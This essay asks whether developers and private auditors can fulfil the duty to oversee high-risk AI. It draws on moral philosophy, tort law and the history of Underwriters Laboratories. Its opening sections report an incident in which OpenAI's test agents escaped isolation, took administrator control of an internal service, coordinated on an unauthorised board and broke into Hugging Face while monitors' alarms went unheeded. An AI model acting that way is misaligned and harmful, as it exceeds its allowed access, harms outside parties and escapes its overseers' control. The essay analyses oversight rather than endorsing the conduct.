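# Can private actors discharge the duty to oversee high-risk technologies?

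## What oversight of a high-risk technology consists of

Some technologies can seriously harm people who have no part in running them. Nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacture are familiar examples, and many researchers and officials now put the most capable AI models in the same group. Oversight of such a technology means checking and constraining how someone else runs it. In the older industries, a state agency usually does much of this work. In AI, the developers (the companies that train and release the most capable models) do a large share of the checking themselves, with help from outside organisations they invite. People disagree about whether private actors can fulfil the duty of oversight this way or whether it must rest with a particular public body. An incident from the summer of 2026 shows what the duty involves in practice.

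### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to seal off their environment from the internet, but some of the agents got out. Between July 11 and July 13, without any human directing them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

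Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its servers before OpenAI did, and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack from end to end. Nobody had yet traced the agents to OpenAI. In its later technical report, OpenAI dates its own detection to July 19 and its warning to Hugging Face to July 20. It told the public on July 21. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

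OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to end. In early July the security team found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The team shut the service down and fixed the vulnerabilities it knew of, and the tests resumed on July 7.

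OpenAI then investigated itself, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings. OpenAI also invited in METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour of AI models. Both investigations produced public reports on August 26. Politicians had started asking questions well before that. A week after the disclosure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Senator Mark Warner was about to meet Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation, and on November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company.

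### Five functions, and who performed them

Oversight can be divided into five jobs: setting standards, inspecting, granting or refusing permission, compelling compliance and punishing violations, and answering to the people at risk. Different people can do these jobs, and each job can be done well or badly independently of the others.

Setting a standard means deciding in advance how safe is safe enough. OpenAI made that decision for these tests when it chose how far to isolate the agents and which safeguards to switch off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI describes the network rules as a balance between security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That may have been reasonable given what the company knew, but the utility went to OpenAI's research, while part of the risk fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, who had no say in the decision. State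 legislatures had also made some rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a wave of state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. However, a duty to publish a plan largely leaves the developer to choose what goes into it.

Inspection means finding out from the inside what happened. The outsiders' inspection here was substantial and appears to have been genuine. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but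 extended the access twice when the investigators pointed out gaps in their data.

OpenAI still had to approve the terms of the investigation. The company set the range of dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR stated that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. The investigators could not run the model chiefly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Redwood Research notes in its copy of the report that the investigators also could not draw data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators agreed not to cover how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

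The last exclusion matters most, because whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June depends on what its staff knew and how they decided, and the public has only the company's account of that. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes Hawley's charge that OpenAI knew of the rogue behaviour and let the evaluations continue. OpenAI replies, in effect, that some people at the company knew, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. An inspector with a right of entry could have checked both versions against internal messages and interviews, but METR and Redwood could not, because the question was outside their terms. METR also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in again, and that this worry affected some of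 their decisions on drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

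Nobody outside OpenAI performed the third function, permitting or refusing. OpenAI's staff launched the tests, let them continue after the June alarm, restarted them in July and began shutting them down on July 19. In June President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before public release. Even a compulsory version would have helped little here. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model, which OpenAI (2026) stated it never intended to release. A regulator can do a great deal to protect the general public from a dangerous medicine by controlling its sale, because the danger arises mainly once the medicine is on sale. These agents did their damage from inside the laboratory, so a body with power to refuse would have needed authority over tests as well as releases.

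Efforts to compel and punish came late. Hawley's letter of September 9 set a deadline of October 1 for documents and for answers to 16 questions, as Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported. Such a letter carries political weight, but a company can answer it thinly unless a subpoena follows. Bonta's suit is based on public nuisance and unfair competition, two broad areas of law that long predate AI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI made AI agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users adequately, as Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI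 after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The attorney general went to court four months after the break-in. A court can punish past conduct and order future changes, but it could not have stopped the run on June 27.

The fifth function is answering to the people at risk, who must be able to demand an explanation and act if it fails to satisfy them. This is easy to confuse with publicity. OpenAI published a notice within a day of linking its agents to the attack, followed by several updates and a long technical report. It also said it was notifying the companies behind other online services on which its agents had used exposed credentials. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that in November Altman called the incident a complete mistake and rejected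 the attorney general's description of it. Some of these statements were more candid than companies' statements usually are after a failure, but Hugging Face's customers had no power to demand an explanation from OpenAI or to act if it was unsatisfactory. Their nearest substitutes were elected officials, but Bonta answers to California's voters and Hawley to Missouri's, and many of the people whom such an attack could harm live in neither state.

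### Running a technology safely and overseeing someone who runs it

Anyone who runs a dangerous activity has a duty of safety, which is to contain the activity, watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. The duty of oversight is to check and constrain how another party meets its duty of safety. OpenAI's failure in July was mostly a failure to meet the duty of safety. If a developer contained its models perfectly for years without any outside scrutiny, it would have met its duty of safety, but the duty of oversight would remain unmet. An operator is also still responsible for its mistakes between inspections, however diligent the inspector is.

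Much of the argument after the incident conflated the duty of safety with the duty of oversight. When Bonta said that AI companies bear the responsibility for developing their models safely, he was talking about the duty of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders was addressing the duty of oversight when he announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and so was Senator Chris Van Hollen when he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information to assess OpenAI's models. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* covers both senators' responses. OpenAI's remedies, which include tighter isolation and more monitoring of what agents do, belong to the duty of safety, so they could all succeed without addressing the senators' complaint.

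The line is less clear inside a large company. OpenAI regularly briefed its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, and a defender of self-regulation will say that such a committee is "someone else" to the engineers who run the tests. Ruling this out by definition would not answer the argument. "Someone else" can therefore include a separate department, or a group of rival firms that police one another, and whether such a checker is separate enough is a question for argument and evidence. Hugging Face performed neither duty towards OpenAI's tests. It defended its own servers, as any victim may, and had no authority over the activity that threatened them.

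### Four kinds of overseer

Under self-regulation, a company or an industry writes and enforces its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, is an example. A third-party audit is an assessment by an organisation outside the company, whoever pays for it. The work of METR and Redwood Research counts as an audit under this broad definition, even though they charged no fee and answered a narrower set of questions than a full audit would.

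A licensed private auditor is also a private organisation, but the state authorises it, supervises it and can disqualify it. METR, by contrast, needed an invitation from OpenAI but no licence. No licensed auditor took part in the Hugging Face investigations. A public body, such as the California attorney general's office, is an organ of the state with legal powers, staffed by officials who answer to government, legislature and courts. Public bodies can hire private experts, and private auditors can work to public rules, so real arrangements often mix the four. It is therefore important to ask who performs each function and who can overrule them.

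### What makes a technology high-risk

A technology is high-risk in the sense used here when it can severely harm people who did not consent to the danger and when outsiders cannot easily check the facts on which the danger depends. Mountaineering needs no special overseer because the people it kills mostly chose to climb. When a technology endangers people who did not consent, the decision to accept the risk cannot simply be left to the parties to a contract. The second condition matters because neighbours, customers and insurers could do much of the checking themselves if the facts were easy to see.

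The July incident meets the condition about hidden facts more clearly than the one about severity. Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were. The public learned only in August that the trouble had begun in May. Even investigators on the premises could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were extremely long, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. They wrote that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

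The damage was modest by the standards of an industrial disaster, though Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any experiment. The agents reached production credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. In its first notice, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. The case for calling the technology high-risk therefore rests on a forecast of what similar agents could do to a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI treats that forecast as serious, and called the incident a "warning shot".

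### Who oversees AI in December 2026

In the United States, no federal agency licenses AI models. Federal arrangements are largely voluntary, such as the scheme for examining models before release and the September 29 White House accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring also describes an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days from early October to report on risks and opportunities, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill Congress was considering in late October. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January. Binding pressure comes mainly from the states, attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. Some states, including California and Illinois, have passed laws on audits, while attorneys general and the FTC enforce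 general law. The European Union has a public supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office, with legal powers over developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with the developers' cooperation, but has no legal power to stop a release.

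## When one party can discharge a duty for another

To discharge a duty is to fulfil it, and sometimes one person can do this for another. A friend can repay a debt for you, for example, but cannot make an apology that you owe. Much of the dispute about private oversight of AI is about whether oversight is more like the debt or the apology. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, not on behalf of any government. If a government had a duty to ensure that someone inspected the tests involved, it is not obvious whether the two organisations' work would count as fulfilling it.

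### Duties that refer back to their bearer

Philosophers' standard distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative duties looks as if it should settle whether one party can discharge a duty for another. An agent-neutral duty gives everyone the same aim, while an agent-relative duty gives different people different aims because its content refers to the person who bears it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew a version of the distinction in 1970, using the words "objective" and "subjective", and later adopted the present terms, which Derek Parfit introduced in 1984.

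Parfit's version concerns aims, while Nagel's concerns reasons. For Nagel, a reason is agent-relative if its general form has to mention the person who has it. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If all that matters is that someone will be happy, I have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally, and my reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that she is my friend, my reason is agent-relative.

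*Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of parental care. If each of us must care for our own family, you and I have different aims. If we must all promote parental care, we share one aim, and it could require me to neglect my own children when that would increase the total care that parents give.

A duty can apply to everyone and still be agent-relative. "Every state must see to the AI built on its own territory" binds all states, but it gives each state a different aim. France's aim concerns the AI built in France, while Japan's concerns the AI built in Japan.

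### McNaughton and Rawling's test

In the 1990s McNaughton and Rawling proposed a formal way to tell the two apart, which Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, explains and criticises. You rewrite the duty in the form "(x)(x must ensure that [...])", where "(x)" means "for every agent x". Then you look inside the square brackets. If you cannot state the duty without mentioning x again there, it is agent-relative. Otherwise it is agent-neutral. The two duties about parents come out as follows, in slightly plainer notation than the original:

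- (x)(x must ensure that [x cares for x's children])
- (x)(x must ensure that [all parents care for their own children])

A duty is agent-relative if x reappears inside the brackets, as in the first line, and agent-neutral if it does not, as in the second.

The test needs the words "cannot state the duty without" because we can add an unnecessary x when stating a duty. For example, "x must ensure that [x ensures that nobody kills the innocent]" requires nothing more than "x must ensure that [nobody kills the innocent]". The x inside the brackets therefore does not make the duty agent-relative.

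Hammerton has two objections to the word "ensure". The first is that doing something, or refraining from it, is not the same as ensuring it. He imagines a gunman who fires at a president and misses only because the president happens to turn his head. The gunman has not killed the president, but it would be odd to say he ensured that he did not. A plain ban on killing is therefore not equivalent to a duty to ensure that one does not kill.

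The second objection concerns duties to do as much as one can. Hammerton's example is Clark Kent, who always goes where he can prevent the most killings but cannot be in two places at once. Clark obeys a rule to minimise killing, but he has not ensured that nobody kills, because some people are still killed. McNaughton and Rawling can reply that "ensure" means "ensure to the best of one's ability". Hammerton, following John Skorupski, objects that applying this qualification to every duty would turn a flat ban on killing into a duty to minimise one's own killings, which could permit a killing that prevents one from killing more people later.

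Hammerton repairs the test by letting the verb vary. Some duties require an agent to ensure something, some to "act such that" it is so, and some to bring it about to the greatest degree possible. The repair doesn't change the part of the test that matters here, which is whether x has to reappear inside the brackets.

### Three versions of the duty to oversee AI

People who say that "someone has to oversee AI" may have quite different duties in mind. Here are three, with x standing for anyone at all in the shared duty and for states in the other two:

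- The shared duty: (x)(x must ensure that [someone oversees AI])
- The territorial duty: (x)(x must ensure that [someone oversees the AI built on x's territory])
- The personal duty: (x)(x must ensure that [x oversees the AI built on x's territory])

The shared duty is agent-neutral, since its brackets contain no x. Hammerton's second objection applies to it, because neither a private citizen nor a small state can ensure that someone oversees every AI model in the world. A more sensible reading is that each party must bring this about as far as it can. On either reading, it does not matter who does the overseeing, so if private auditors check and constrain the developers well enough, everyone's aim is achieved.

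The territorial duty is agent-relative because it gives each state an aim about the AI built in its own territory. If the philosopher Robert Goodin is right that special responsibilities are often a way of assigning to particular parties what everyone owes, this duty may derive from the shared duty. However, the territorial duty requires only that someone oversees the AI, so a state could meet it by setting up an inspectorate, hiring a firm or relying on an international body, provided that it made sure the work got done.

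Only the personal duty requires the state to do the overseeing itself. Whoever holds such a duty must perform the act themselves, as with the duty to apologize.

McNaughton and Rawling's test puts the territorial duty and the personal duty in the same class because x reappears in the brackets of both. But private oversight depends on x's role there, and x is only the owner of the territory in the territorial duty, while in the personal duty x is also the subject of "oversees". Leaving out this difference is not a fault in the test, since McNaughton and Rawling designed it to sort moral theories, not to determine who may do a job for whom.

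An agent-neutral duty can also require a particular party to act, as the parents example showed. Another example is "(x)(x must ensure that [every state itself oversees the AI built on its territory])". No x appears inside the brackets, so everyone shares the aim, but even excellent oversight by a private auditor could not achieve it.

Two arguments therefore fail without a further premise about whether it matters who does the overseeing: that private firms cannot discharge the duty because it belongs to the state in particular, and that anyone can discharge it because everyone shares it. The legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel try to supply such a premise for the first argument with their account of inherently public goods. Without one, the territorial duty is the natural starting point for a state, and the next question is what the state must do before it can count someone else's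 work as fulfilling that duty.

### Passing a duty to a group

Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, give an account of how duties move from individuals to groups such as states. They imagine a poor community of a hundred people in which an earthquake destroys everything that ten of them own. None of the other ninety can do much for the victims alone, but together they could set up a body that provides food and shelter. Each of the ninety has a duty to do what she can at a cost that is not disproportionate. One of them, Tui, can discharge this duty by passing it to a collective, which is a group with its own procedure for making decisions. She has to take four steps:

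1. She does what she can, within the limits of proportionate cost, to bring about a collective that is able to help the victims.
2. She wills that the collective help them on her behalf.
3. She communicates this to the collective.
4. She does what she can, within the same limits, to reach a reasonable belief that the collective will in fact help.

When the collective is a state that already exists, the first step usually means joining it, reforming it or checking on it. The third step requires political participation, such as voting, protesting or signing a petition. The fourth may require only following the political news, or even just trust, where that is reasonable.

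Strictly speaking, the relief body acquires a new duty rather than taking over Tui's. The new duty has the same justification as hers but is fitted to the body's greater abilities. Tui could never have fed and housed ten people, so she never had a duty to do it. The relief body meets its duty by giving its members roles, such as housing two victims or baking ten loaves of bread.

Surprisingly, it follows that if Tui takes all four steps and the relief body then fails, she has still discharged her original duty. She acquires a new one when she discovers the failure. Where the need continues for years, as with climate change, people have to keep willing, communicating and checking, and so discharge the duty again and again. Treating Tui's original duty as discharged is lenient, but plausible for someone in her position, who had little power over the outcome.

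Collins and Lawford-Smith also describe how a duty can disappear without anyone discharging it. A man might reasonably but wrongly believe that he has no duty to help limit climate change. His state acts on his behalf anyway and taxes his petrol, which he pays only because he fears punishment. His duty dissolves because the state has secured the good that was its point, leaving him nothing to do. But he gets no credit for fulfilling it, since he neither willed the result nor asked for it. Similarly, if New Zealand took in every climate refugee from the Pacific islands, other states would no longer have a duty to take them, though they might owe New Zealand compensation.

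The work of METR and Redwood Research fits dissolution better than transfer. If the American government had a territorial duty to see that someone inspected OpenAI's tests, their report may have dissolved part of that duty. It cannot have dissolved all of it, because a duty dissolves only to the extent that someone actually secures the good, and whatever fell outside the investigators' agreed terms still needed inspecting. A government that relies on dissolution also has no control over the next case. If OpenAI invited no one, or METR declined, the government would again have the full duty and would not have prepared to meet it.

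### What changes when a state hires a firm

The villagers pass their duty from people who are too weak to act alone to a body that can act for them. A state that hires an auditor may gain expertise, but it passes its task to a firm that starts with far less power than the state has. The firm has no right to enter a laboratory against the developer's will, forbid a test or impose a fine unless the law gives it one. A contract can therefore hand over much of the work of inspection, but not, by itself, the power to refuse permission or to punish.

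Collins and Lawford-Smith briefly argue that states can "contract out" some of their duties, for example by hiring a private military company to help fight a just war. The company then acquires a duty of its own, and the state discharges its duty by making the contract and keeping its side of it.

That standard looks too easy to meet in the case of oversight. A state that signed a contract with an auditor and paid the bill would meet it even if the auditor inspected carelessly and nobody had properly overseen the developer. The four steps suggest a better standard, although Collins and Lawford-Smith wrote them for individuals. To pass on a task, a state would need a reasonable belief that the firm will do it, and what counts as reasonable depends on what one can find out. Tui may have only reputation and the news to go on, but a ministry can read the auditor's working papers, repeat a sample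 of its inspections and replace it if the work is poor. If the ministry does none of this, its belief that the auditor will do the task is hardly reasonable.

If citizens passed their own duties to the state, the contract also means they need grounds to believe both that the auditor inspects properly and that the state would notice if it did not. They would have very little evidence for either if the contract were confidential and the audit unpublished.

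States have some duties that they cannot contract out. One example from Collins and Lawford-Smith is Australia's duty to apologise to Aboriginal people for forcibly removing children from their families. Australia had to make the apology itself, as it did in 2008, and could not have hired someone to make it. Collins and Lawford-Smith explain this by calling the duty agent-relative, but that explanation is too broad, because the territorial duty is also agent-relative and a state can meet it through a firm. A state cannot hire someone to apologise because the duty to apologise is one of personal performance.

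Even then, a state can only act through people. When a suitably senior official apologises in that role and on the state's instructions, the state apologises. A duty of personal performance therefore allows a state to use its own officials, but it is hard to say who counts as one. Collins and Lawford-Smith note that international law treats the conduct of an "entity" as an act of the state if the state's law empowers it to exercise governmental authority. Someone could argue on this basis that a private auditor with statutory powers acts as the state, and so could discharge even a duty of personal performance. But the rule comes from a text on states' responsibility for wrongful acts, and it prevents a state from denying responsibility for harm that such a body does. It does not follow that the body's good work counts morally as the state's own performance.

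### Non-delegable duties in law

Courts ordinarily do not hold a person liable for an independent contractor's negligence if that person took reasonable care to choose a competent contractor. A non-delegable duty is an exception. The person who owes it may use others to perform it, but remains liable if they are negligent.

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl went with her class to a public swimming pool for a lesson during school hours. She got into difficulties and suffered a serious brain injury. A contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, who did not work for Essex County Council, the authority responsible for her school. The girl's lawyers argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty and was liable for any negligence by either of them. A High Court judge struck out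 the argument before trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision by two to one. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the argument.

Lord Sumption gave the main judgment. He wanted to keep the exception from swallowing the ordinary rule, so he set out five features that mark these cases, leaving aside an older group about hazards:

1. The claimant is a child or a patient, or for some other reason is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
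2. A relationship that existed before the accident put the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and from it a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs this duty personally, through employees or through outsiders.
4. The defendant has handed to an outsider a function that is an integral part of the duty, together with the custody and control of the claimant that go with it.
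5. The outsider was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

The swimming lesson had all five, at least on the limited facts before the court. The school had undertaken to provide teaching and supervision, and swimming was part of its teaching. The school chose the place, and the contractor's staff had the same control over the girl as a teacher would have had. The law obliged her parents to entrust her to a school, and they could not judge the contractor's competence. Lady Hale agreed, and added that a school does not discharge its responsibility simply by choosing apparently competent people. She asked whether an ordinary person would understand why a child injured in a swimming lesson could sue a school that employed its own swimming teachers but not one that used a contractor.

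Under the same judgment, however, a body that only has to arrange for something is not liable when a carefully chosen contractor does it negligently. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that a council was not liable for the negligence of a taxi firm it had hired to drive children to school, because the council's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport.

The case then went to trial, and in February 2015 the judge, Blake, found both the teacher and the lifeguard negligent (*Woodland v Maxwell & Ors*). Essex was therefore directly liable, according to Local Government Lawyer, and its attempt to recover money from the lifeguard failed. Ashfords' *Woodland the case continues* reports that the lifeguard was insured, but that the judge placed the main responsibility on the teacher, who was uninsured. Lady Hale had anticipated this kind of problem, pointing out that large organisations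 may outsource their responsibilities to much poorer and underinsured contractors.

The name "non-delegable" is misleading, because the defendant can usually delegate the work and may even have to. Lord Sumption quotes a judge in a 1938 mining case who held that an owner without technical qualifications must perform a duty of technical management through someone else, and remains responsible if that person fails. A government that knows less about AI than the developers do could be in much the same position. It might have good reason to hire experts, but hiring them would not end its responsibility.

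The High Court of Australia developed the idea further in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), when it held a diocese liable for a priest's sexual abuse of a 13-year-old boy in 1969. Under the lead judgment, engaging a competent person does not discharge a non-delegable duty, because that person must in fact take reasonable care. Five of the judges agreed that a delegate's intentional wrongdoing can also breach the duty. If the same approach applied to oversight, a body with a non-delegable duty would be liable for an auditor who falsified a report as well as for one who was careless.

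Parliaments can also make a duty non-delegable. Bell (2025), in *Statutory duties of care for construction work*, describes a 2020 New South Wales law, passed after widespread defects in apartment buildings, that gives those who carry out construction work a duty of care and forbids them to delegate it. In December 2024 the High Court of Australia held, by four judges to three, that a property developer and a builder could not reduce their liability under this law by assigning shares of it to their subcontractors. They have to pursue the subcontractors separately. The minority thought it odd that a main contractor might be liable when a subcontractor it had reasonably chosen did careless work in a specialist field that the main contractor did not understand.

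The minority's worry is partly justified for AI, where the client may be unable to judge the specialist's work. But if the client is not liable when the specialist fails, the loss can fall on the victims, who did not choose the specialist and are even less able to judge the work.

These cases do not show that a public agency would be liable in court for a negligent AI audit. The people an AI agent might harm are not in the agency's custody as a pupil is in a school's, so the second feature in *Woodland* is missing. The danger of the technology would not make up for its absence, because Lord Sumption held that the question cannot depend simply on the degree of risk. English law does impose non-delegable duties on those who hire contractors for exceptionally hazardous work, although Lord Sumption doubted many of the distinctions in those decisions. The decisions would be more relevant to a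 developer's duty of safety than to a duty of oversight. A statute is a more likely basis for holding an agency liable. The UK Supreme Court accepted that where a statute gives a body a positive duty to perform a function, the body can remain responsible for those to whom it entrusts the work. Whether it does depends largely on exactly what the statute requires of the body.

### A developer, an auditor and an agency

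Suppose a developer plans to test how well its models can attack software, much as OpenAI did. A public agency has duties concerning such tests and hires a private auditor with a good record. The auditor looks only at the logs the developer selects, misses signs that agents have already reached the internet, and reports that the isolation is sound. The agency lets the test go ahead, and the agents get out and disable a hospital's computers.

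The developer has the duty of safety throughout. It may hire contractors to build the isolation and cite the auditor's report as evidence that it took care, but the report does not transfer the duty to the auditor. The auditor took on its own duty when it accepted the work, and it failed to fulfill that duty. Whether the agency also failed depends on how the legislature worded the agency's duty.

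If the statute requires the agency to arrange for a qualified auditor to inspect each test, the agency has discharged its duty. It chose carefully, and it is in the same position as the council that hired the taxi firm. The auditor is liable for the careless inspection, but if it is a small company without insurance, the hospital may recover nothing from it.

If the statute requires the agency to ensure that each test receives a competent inspection, the agency has the territorial duty. The auditor was allowed to do the inspection but did not do it competently, so the agency has failed even though it chose the auditor carefully. The agency must answer to the public for this, and if the legislature has made it liable in damages, it must also pay the hospital and then try to recover the money from the auditor.

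If the statute requires the agency's own officials to inspect, the agency failed in its duty when it hired the auditor to inspect instead. It would have failed even if the inspection had been flawless and no agent had escaped.

If the auditor instead finds the signs and warns the agency, but the agency lets the test proceed anyway, the auditor has done its job. The auditor had no power to stop the test, so if a statute gives the agency that power, the agency is responsible for failing to use it.

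Finally, suppose the agency never hires anyone, but the developer invites a good auditor on its own initiative, follows the auditor's advice, and runs the test without incident. Nobody needs to inspect that test again. But if the agency's duty was to ensure a competent inspection, it is in the same position as Hammerton's gunman, who did not kill the president but did nothing to ensure that he would not. If the developer doesn't invite an auditor to its next test, nobody will inspect it.

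## The case that developers and the auditors they hire are enough

People who think developers and their chosen auditors can meet the duty to oversee AI argue that, if the duty requires only that someone does the work well, it should go to whoever does it best. They can accept that states have the territorial duty, but they consider developers the best candidates to do the work because developers know the most, can act fastest and lose heavily when they fail. The outside auditors' role is to catch what the developers miss.

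### Knowledge and speed

A developer's staff know how they trained a model, which safeguards they have switched off for a test, and what the model's logs normally look like. An outsider has to learn all this, usually from the same staff. The developer is also present when the danger arises, which may be during a test of a model that is never released, as happened in July.

A developer can also end a test within minutes by cutting off its computing power, while governments usually work more slowly. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Trump's June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days. A month may be sensible for studying a finished model, but it is too long for responding to an incident like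 the attack on Hugging Face, which took three days.

The National Law Review points out that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, while a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may last longer. This is a good argument for leaving the technical details to people who understand them, but a weaker one for having no legal requirement at all, since a law could require effective controls without describing them.

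OpenAI's response to the alarm of June 27 is a problem for this part of the case, since the company had the expertise to interpret the alarm and the power to stop the run. A defender can reply that a government inspector would have understood the alarm less well. That may be true, but knowledge and speed only help if the people who have them are willing to interrupt valuable work.

### What a developer stands to lose

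Defenders think developers are willing to oversee their own technology because failure is expensive. A company that causes a disaster can lose customers, staff and investors, and its victims can sue. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu also reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay is some evidence that safety problems affect a developer's financial plans, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

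*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out when the threat of a lawsuit can substitute for regulation. Liability has the advantage when the people running an activity know more about its risks than a regulator. It is also cheap to administer, because courts have to act only when someone has been harmed. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay, or when that party is unlikely to be sued.

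A developer's financial incentive to take precautions depends on how much of the damage from an accident it could pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage by one percentage point. On average it prevents $100 million of damage, so a developer that would have to pay for all of the damage should take it. If the developer could pay only $3 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would save it just $30 million on average, which is less than the precaution costs.

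The largest developers can pay for more damage than most companies can, and they know more about their models than regulators do. On Shavell's account, liability should therefore work fairly well for moderate-sized accidents that victims can trace. It should work worst for the catastrophes that make people call AI a high-risk technology, and for attacks whose source the victim cannot identify, as was the case at first for Hugging Face.

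Insurance could fill part of this gap. Even an insurer with no concern for the public has a financial reason to demand precautions before it agrees to cover a developer's accidents, and it can compare one developer with another. American fire insurers did something very similar in the 1890s.

### Underwriters Laboratories

The 1893 world's fair in Chicago used electric light on a scale few visitors had ever seen, and fire insurers were nervous about the wiring. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, came to examine it and then persuaded insurers in the city to pay for a permanent testing laboratory. The laboratory opened in 1894 with about $350 worth of equipment and became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, took over as its sponsor.

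UL's sponsors would have to pay for fires caused by any dangerous cable it passed, so they wanted accurate results regardless of what the manufacturer hoped for. UL's engineers tested samples and published lists of the products that passed. In the first decade of the twentieth century, UL began letting manufacturers put its label on certain products and sent inspectors to the factories to check that the goods still matched the samples.

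At first the pressure to get the UL mark was commercial. An insurer could charge more to cover a building with unlisted equipment, or refuse to cover it, so builders had a reason to ask for listed products and manufacturers had a reason to submit to the tests. A manufacturer without UL's approval could find it hard to sell anything, even though UL had no power to close a factory.

Public law soon added to this pressure. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other interested groups agreed on a National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring, which many cities and states later adopted as law. Local inspectors came to rely on the marks of laboratories such as UL to decide whether equipment was acceptable. By 1988, when the US Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, the commercial and legal pressures were hard to separate. The court observed that private laboratories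 normally would not list products outside the code, that many inspectors and contractors would not use them, and that many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from the code.

After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, federal workplace rules required employers to use approved versions of many kinds of equipment, and some of the rules named UL and one competitor as the approvers. Since 1988, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has instead recognised any laboratory that meets its conditions, and it can withdraw that recognition. UL is now effectively a licensed private auditor for this part of its work. Manufacturers' fees have replaced the insurers' subsidy that once funded UL, and its testing business is now a publicly traded company.

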